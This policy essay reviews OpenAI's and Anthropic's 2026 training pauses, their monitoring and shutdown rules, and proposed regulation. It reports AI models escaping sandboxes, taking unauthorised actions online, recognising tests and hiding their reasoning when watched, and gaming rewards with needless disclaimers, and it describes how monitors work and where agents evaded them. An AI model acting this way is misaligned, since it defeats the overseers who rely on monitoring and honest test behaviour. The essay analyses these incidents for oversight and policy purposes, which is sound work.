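OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first was the Hugging Face attack, and the second was early evidence that Astra, a model then in development that had no part in the attack, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

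The announcement names no executive or committee as the decision-maker. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, so the company had less discretion in that case. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

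Immediately after the attack, OpenAI halted jobs on its research clusters in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then checked the jobs one by one. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned RL run for longer. According to Fortune (2026), smaller training runs and tests, other research, and work on customer products continued while the largest run was on hold.

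Before restarting, OpenAI wanted better isolation of code written by models, tighter limits on network access, wider monitoring and more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It announced no test score or other measurable standard for the restart. It mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure. Experts told Fortune that investigating the attack probably took $4 million to $15 million of compute, but that estimate leaves out idle chips and lost time.

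According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI's evidence of better behaviour included tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of these tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that in outside safety tests Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If Astra also recognised the tests modelled on the attack, its perfect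 score is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

### The power to stop a job within 30 minutes

OpenAI also gave its staff a rule for stopping work without waiting for senior managers. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

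The monitoring covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered every other use of Astra with tools.

The 30-minute rule delegates the power to stop runs but not to start them, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. This makes sense because a short pause is cheap and easy to undo. Pausing 20,000 chips for an hour at $2 per chip-hour wastes $40,000. If a real breach would cost $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.4 per cent.

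Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic in a September article, but under OpenAI's own wording, people decide whether to pause. An agent could therefore act for about an hour before anyone stopped it, if the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes. OpenAI also did not specify in its August announcement what happens if the three teams disagree or who may restart the job. If a research manager could restart it at once, the pause would achieve little.

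Staff may also be too quick to dismiss an alert as false. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

By November, OpenAI had arranged for work to stop automatically if its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

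### The September pause

OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, an article in the Russian outlet The Insider, also connects the pause with reports about agents collecting data from US government websites. Some had gone beyond their tasks and found developers' access keys on the Department of Education's site.

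OpenAI says the pause was its own decision, made without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This pause was broader than the summer pause. It stopped RL training, testing and internal use of the most capable models, though work on weaker models could presumably continue.

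During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the results. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They used these to get out of their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. They did not find an easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from the monitors.

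OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, ending the pause after 11 days. The pause had option value because it produced new information, without which OpenAI would have resumed training in an environment that its own models could escape.

The company has said the pause hurt it competitively but not by how much. It expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $1.5 billion over the 11 days of the pause if it spent evenly. If half of that went to R&D, as in 2025, the pause could have idled at most about $750 million of R&D compute. The true figure was probably much lower, because the agents looking for weaknesses also needed chips.

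On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several vulnerabilities at OpenAI from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

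### Safety cases as a condition for training

On 28 September, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI published its proposal to require structured safety documentation for frontier RL runs. Unlike the 30-minute rule, this requirement would apply even if no monitor had detected a problem.

A safety case for a training run might start from the claim that the model cannot reach the internet. The developer would list the barriers around the model, report how long and how hard other models had tried to break through them, and explain why the model in training was unlikely to do better. It would also state what would invalidate the argument, such as a new tool or a large gain in hacking ability. If any such change occurred during the run, the developer would have to make its case again before continuing.

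A model can change during a training run. OpenAI says safety cases for AI cannot easily match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unfamiliar complexity. Tests at one checkpoint may therefore be a poor guide to the model's behaviour several weeks later.

On 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Its reviews between stages of development would not be enough to carry out the September proposal, because RL training happens within the research stage, where the July and September failures also occurred. A board would still need to see a safety case for each large run.

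### Anthropic's paused training environments

Anthropic's summer hold applied to reinforcement learning (RL) environments. An RL environment consists of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and the rules for scoring its attempts. A training run uses many environments, so a developer can withdraw the dangerous ones and keep training on the rest.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside evaluator's test environment was connected to the internet when it should not have been. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests.

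Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused internal tests as well. It also paused the higher-risk RL environments for those models for several weeks. The company told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of the environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Like OpenAI, Anthropic does not name the person or committee that made the decision in its account.

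Anthropic built a detector for tests that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It had to change the design for RL training because a model might otherwise learn to evade the detector. Most RL training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments were still on hold for a manual review and others for an updated detector. Anthropic did not say how much the pause cost.

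Anthropic had found problems with its environments earlier in the year. In February it discarded three days of RL training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its scoring. For example, the model added excessive disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, changed the environments and resumed training.

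In April Anthropic froze all changes to its main set of RL environments for about a month. Staff had been building environments faster than reviewers could check them. During the freeze Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for faults and put them back into use only after repairing them.

An experiment supports Anthropic's view that these faults matter. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its isolated environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Withdrawing faulty environments therefore probably removes one cause of dangerous behaviour, although Anthropic doesn't claim it is the only cause.

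The pause did not solve the underlying problem. In a September follow-up, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that the most worrying behaviour was still difficult to find in advance.

### The delay of pretraining to January

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had raised its safety standards for training the next generation and wanted time to meet them, especially by protecting model weights from theft and better aligning the model with human values.

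Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of its capabilities teams. It also set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Separately, it postponed the general release of some advanced models and delayed the full internal use of one, as UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports.

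Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. The delay was still in force in early December, so nobody could yet tell how strictly Anthropic would apply this condition.

Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers in the meantime, so it mainly loses time. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. By his figures, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China if Chinese developers kept their pace. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

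### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. He suggests that legislation require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

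A wait of W days delays research by less than W days, because staff can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, then

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From a 60-day wait | From a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
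| 10 times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's promise far too small. He supposes that, once AI systems start improving themselves, they would be beyond Anthropic's control after six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days each time would then gain 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near a cliff who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

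He deliberately makes his estimate generous to Anthropic by assuming no progress during the waits. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the six waits would gain only 42 days. Adding the six-week pretraining delay to his 84 days gives 126 days, or about four months, which would hardly change his conclusion.

However, the wait is also meant to give researchers time to examine a model before it contributes to the next one. If they found a serious fault in that time, Anthropic could keep the model out of research for much longer than 14 days. The benefit depends on how often two weeks of tests would reveal such a fault. Anthropic did not detect the behaviour behind the July incidents before release, which suggests that its tests could easily miss one.

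Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that competitors will do the same. Häggström believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do, and he wants the leading labs to stop unilaterally.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that careful developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

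Amodei also thinks that a leading company can improve its competitors' behaviour. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He accepts that this works better for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

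Häggström and Amodei disagree mainly about whether anyone can build much more capable AI safely. If Häggström is right that the project will probably end in catastrophe, a competitor's progress is a poor reason to continue. But if Amodei is right that a careful developer can keep the danger very small, stopping could leave the technology to less careful companies. The waiting period provides little evidence for either view.

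### What the companies' own accounts can show

Twice in three months, OpenAI stopped frontier training for a week or two, repaired its systems and started again. These holds show that a short pause can be practical for a developer.

It is much harder to tell whether the holds reduced the amount of training. The companies gave no chip-hour figures for the work they stopped, or for whatever used the chips instead. They may also have made up some of the lost time. A six-week run that starts two weeks late can still finish on the original date if the developer gives it 50 per cent more chips with no loss of efficiency. A compute envelope would rule this out if the company also reduced the quarter's total during the hold.

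A common measure of AI capabilities would help outsiders see whether progress had slowed. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and has published changes in its models' scores. InfoCom reports that the figures come from the company's internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

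The public record is probably also incomplete. OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it was over, and gave its full account of the October restart three weeks later. A company has little reason to publicise that managers refused a pause their staff had asked for. The reported holds don't show how often such refusals happened, so they are weak evidence of how readily either company stops a training run.

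The companies also had their own reasons to publicise the pauses. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common standards that would let developers be cautious without falling behind rivals. The argument may be correct, but it is more persuasive if the pause seems to have set OpenAI back significantly, and nobody outside the company can check how much it did.

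Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the summer pause a positive sign. To her, pacing means labs taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her comments, says there is no assurance that the companies will take that time under market pressure. Rodriguez expects that pressure to grow as AI systems do more of the research, because a rival could then make several months' progress during a one-month pause.

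All the completed holds were fairly short, and each company restarted after judging its own repairs sufficient. Neither has said that it permanently abandoned a large run for safety reasons. A stronger test would be a run that stayed on hold past its planned restart date, despite serious harm to the company, because the company had not met a standard it published in advance. Anthropic's January deadline could provide such a test, although only Anthropic can decide whether it is "not satisfied". Embedded evaluators could make the result more convincing if they saw the detailed criteria before January and could publish their own view of whether Anthropic had met them.

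## What laws and outside reviewers can require

Anthropic can set and move its own January deadline because no US law requires a developer to get permission before training a model. Laws in the EU, California and New York impose duties, mostly about disclosure, on developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute. None of these laws limits how much compute a developer may hold, use in a year or use on one run.

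### Compute as a trigger for disclosure

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP could pose a systemic risk, roughly meaning serious harm across the EU. The developer must give the European Commission the two-week notice described earlier. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it can start the run without waiting for an answer. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

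It is less clear how far these duties apply during training. The Commission's 2025 guidelines say a model's lifecycle begins at the start of its main pretraining run, but the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a developer restrict a model's sale or withdraw it, but by then the developer has already used the compute to train it.

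The scope of the duty to report incidents is also uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public software library. The company has also not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a developer may not have to report a model that breaks out of a test but does little damage.

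California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and RL training. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries give the office regular information about unreleased models, but it cannot stop a run based on them. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

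A company can also publish one framework and follow another. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Mowshowitz takes this as evidence that the company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses similar thresholds but requires incident reports within 72 hours. The bill that legislators first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban.

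President Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Amodei wanted the order to require tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

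| Measure | What triggers it | When it applies | Power to refuse or stop training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice within two weeks of knowing; other duties mainly for models on the market | No power to refuse a run; the Commission can restrict sales |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | At release, after incidents, and every three months for internal use | None |
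| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | From January 2027, with incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Federal order of June 2026 | A developer volunteers a frontier model | Before public release | None |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and uses it only to speed up its own research. It has to cover the risks in its summaries to California, but it can argue that most of the EU's duties don't apply, and the federal scheme has no release to examine. Developers already work this way. METR found that the models behind Anthropic's faster research in 2026 were unreleased, and that three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

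### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked and fix any faults. An independent external auditor or evaluator would also assess the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from all of them and make sure the company dealt with problems.

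The Accord has no legal force, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says it may later make sense to turn the Accord's steps into law. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report around the start of February 2027 on AI's risks and opportunities.

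The board committee could serve as a review board for compute, but it would receive reports on safety controls and not on spending, as the companies' existing review bodies do.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor under the Accord might visit only occasionally. By contrast, Amodei (2026) promised in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to admit embedded evaluators to Anthropic. These evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Altman wrote the same day that OpenAI would do the same, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

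On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

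Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic also plans a middle tier of evaluators who receive more information and can publish without approval.

These terms followed a dispute. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open in the talks. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to be open about limits on access. Experts also worry that evaluators may not be independent, because each company chooses its own evaluators.

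Anyone checking a compute budget would find it particularly hard to publish the figures. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic considers information about its compute and training commercially sensitive, and offers evaluators deep access in exchange for evidence and reasoned conclusions that they can share. An evaluator with access to the scheduler's records could announce that Anthropic had stayed within its budget, but readers might have to trust the figures without seeing them.

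A separate METR review, published on 5 November, shows how much redactions can matter. METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so someone who tracked only the size of Anthropic's training runs would have missed the change.

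METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that the redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

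Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. A reviewer concerned about safety might well agree that helping others go faster is dangerous, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a redaction is necessary or just convenient for the developer.

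Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Evaluators can publicly contradict a developer, but METR cannot make Anthropic accept its interpretation or hold back a training run.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says he thinks the comparison counts against the company, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

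The difference in authority is probably more important. Companies give METR access voluntarily, and METR, unlike a bank examiner, does not work for a regulator that can order a company to stop an unsafe practice. METR accepts no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Amodei would like lawmakers to draw on bank supervision when they write rules for evaluators, according to the Turkish report *Anthropic CEO'su Amodei, yapay zeka mevzuatı için 5 ilke*.

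Mowshowitz praises both companies for giving evaluators access but thinks they have delivered less than they promised. He argues that full access is expensive and annoying even for a well-meaning company, because it has intellectual property to protect.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

Amodei's November essay proposes legislation for companies at or near the frontier. He argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments could be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives his five principles in some detail:

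- Companies would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could block its release, its training or its internal use.
- Companies would have to give independent evaluators access close to an employee's.
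- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of ability without meeting matching standards of safety and security.

The power to block internal training goes beyond existing laws. But none of the principles limits how much compute a company may use, so a developer that passed every test could train as many models as it could afford.

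If the authorities have to find an unacceptable risk before they can block a training run, and the developer can train in the meantime, a month-long run could be over before they decide. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the risk assessment while the developer is still designing the model, or by forbidding the developer to start training until the authorities reply, which would amount to a licence.

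The waiting period avoids this problem because it begins automatically, without anyone having to prove danger. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control. How well the waiting period works depends heavily on how the law defines "significantly more capable". Suppose the wait applies to any model that scores at least 5 points more on some index than the company's previous one. A developer could train five models, each 4 points better than the last, and gain 20 points without ever waiting. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that had already completed a wait.

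Mowshowitz supports independently audited risk assessments but doubts that anyone could specify them so that an unwilling company couldn't easily game them. He also argues that legally required tests would add little unless a bad result has consequences, because the major developers already test their models and use outside testers. He wants Anthropic to explain how the rules would ensure those consequences.

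Amodei would make the federal law a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He would also keep existing liability law, so a company that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay for the harm it caused even if it had followed every safety rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability gives a developer a reason to consider harm to outsiders when deciding whether to start a training run. But it is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

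### OpenAI's proposal for a capability limit

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposes a limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

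They would set the thresholds using perplexity alongside other tests. Pachocki had proposed a common ceiling eight days earlier. He gave scores in a logarithmic form called cross-entropy loss, with about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If the logarithm is natural, then

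perplexity = e^loss

and GPT-4's perplexity is about 2.5. On average, the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it had to choose among two and a half equally likely options. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they would be. He does not propose that range as the ceiling.

Unlike a compute cap, a limit on how low a model's perplexity may go would not loosen as training methods improved. A developer whose new method needed only a tenth of the compute would still have to stop at the same perplexity. However, a developer could evade the limit by moving compute to RL training, just as it could evade a cap that counted only pretraining.

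The central difference between the two proposals is who decides, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei wants legislation that lets the authorities block training. Altman and Brockman rely on standards shared between developers and give governments no specific role. Their proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Altman called the limit a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

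OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities. It also called for an international authority to inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or compute.

An agreement between competitors may be illegal without government support. In July 2026 Altman said it was hard to find a way to slow down that would not look like collusion between the leading labs, according to Inc. Russia. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination face legal obstacles and would need the government's help. OpenAI's proposal might therefore need legislation too. The two proposals are otherwise fairly compatible. Amodei's last principle requires a way to measure capability, and he has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

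### Objections to outside control

In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, says that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. A regulator with this power could block one company's training run for political reasons and approve a friendlier company's dangerous one. Amodei wants the authorities to follow a clear procedure before they block a model, which would at least give a court something to review. Specific standards, such as those for protecting weights from theft, would leave less room for favouritism than a general finding of unacceptable risk. A fixed waiting period would leave even less, unless the agency could extend it as often as it liked.

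Le Pogam also argues that regulating frontier labs with large legal departments lets them write the rules and shut out competitors. Because Amodei's rules would apply only at or near the frontier, a small company would escape them until it had almost caught up. Compliance could then be a real burden. At $20 million a year, it would take 4 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million, but only 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's at its third-quarter rate. A government could reduce this disadvantage by paying for the tests itself. The waiting period would probably help competitors, since it holds back whoever has the newest and most capable model.

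Trump, among others, has warned that strict regulation could slow US progress and let China close the gap. Amodei responds that the US should restrict China at the same time, by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access from China to data centres, and doing more to stop Chinese developers from stealing or distilling American models. Mowshowitz supports the three export-control bills that Amodei endorses, and thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests.

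This reply is more convincing for one waiting period than for a series of them. A 90-day wait delays research by 45 days if the new model would have doubled the speed of research. Over four generations of models, these delays would add up to 180 days, which would use up nearly all of a six-month lead, or half of a 12-month one, if Chinese developers kept their pace. To preserve the lead, export controls and better security would have to slow Chinese developers by about the same amount.

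Others think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. The argument about China would not apply to such a pause, so Amodei would have to defend his opposition with his other two reasons, that AI's benefits are great and that careful developers can build it safely.
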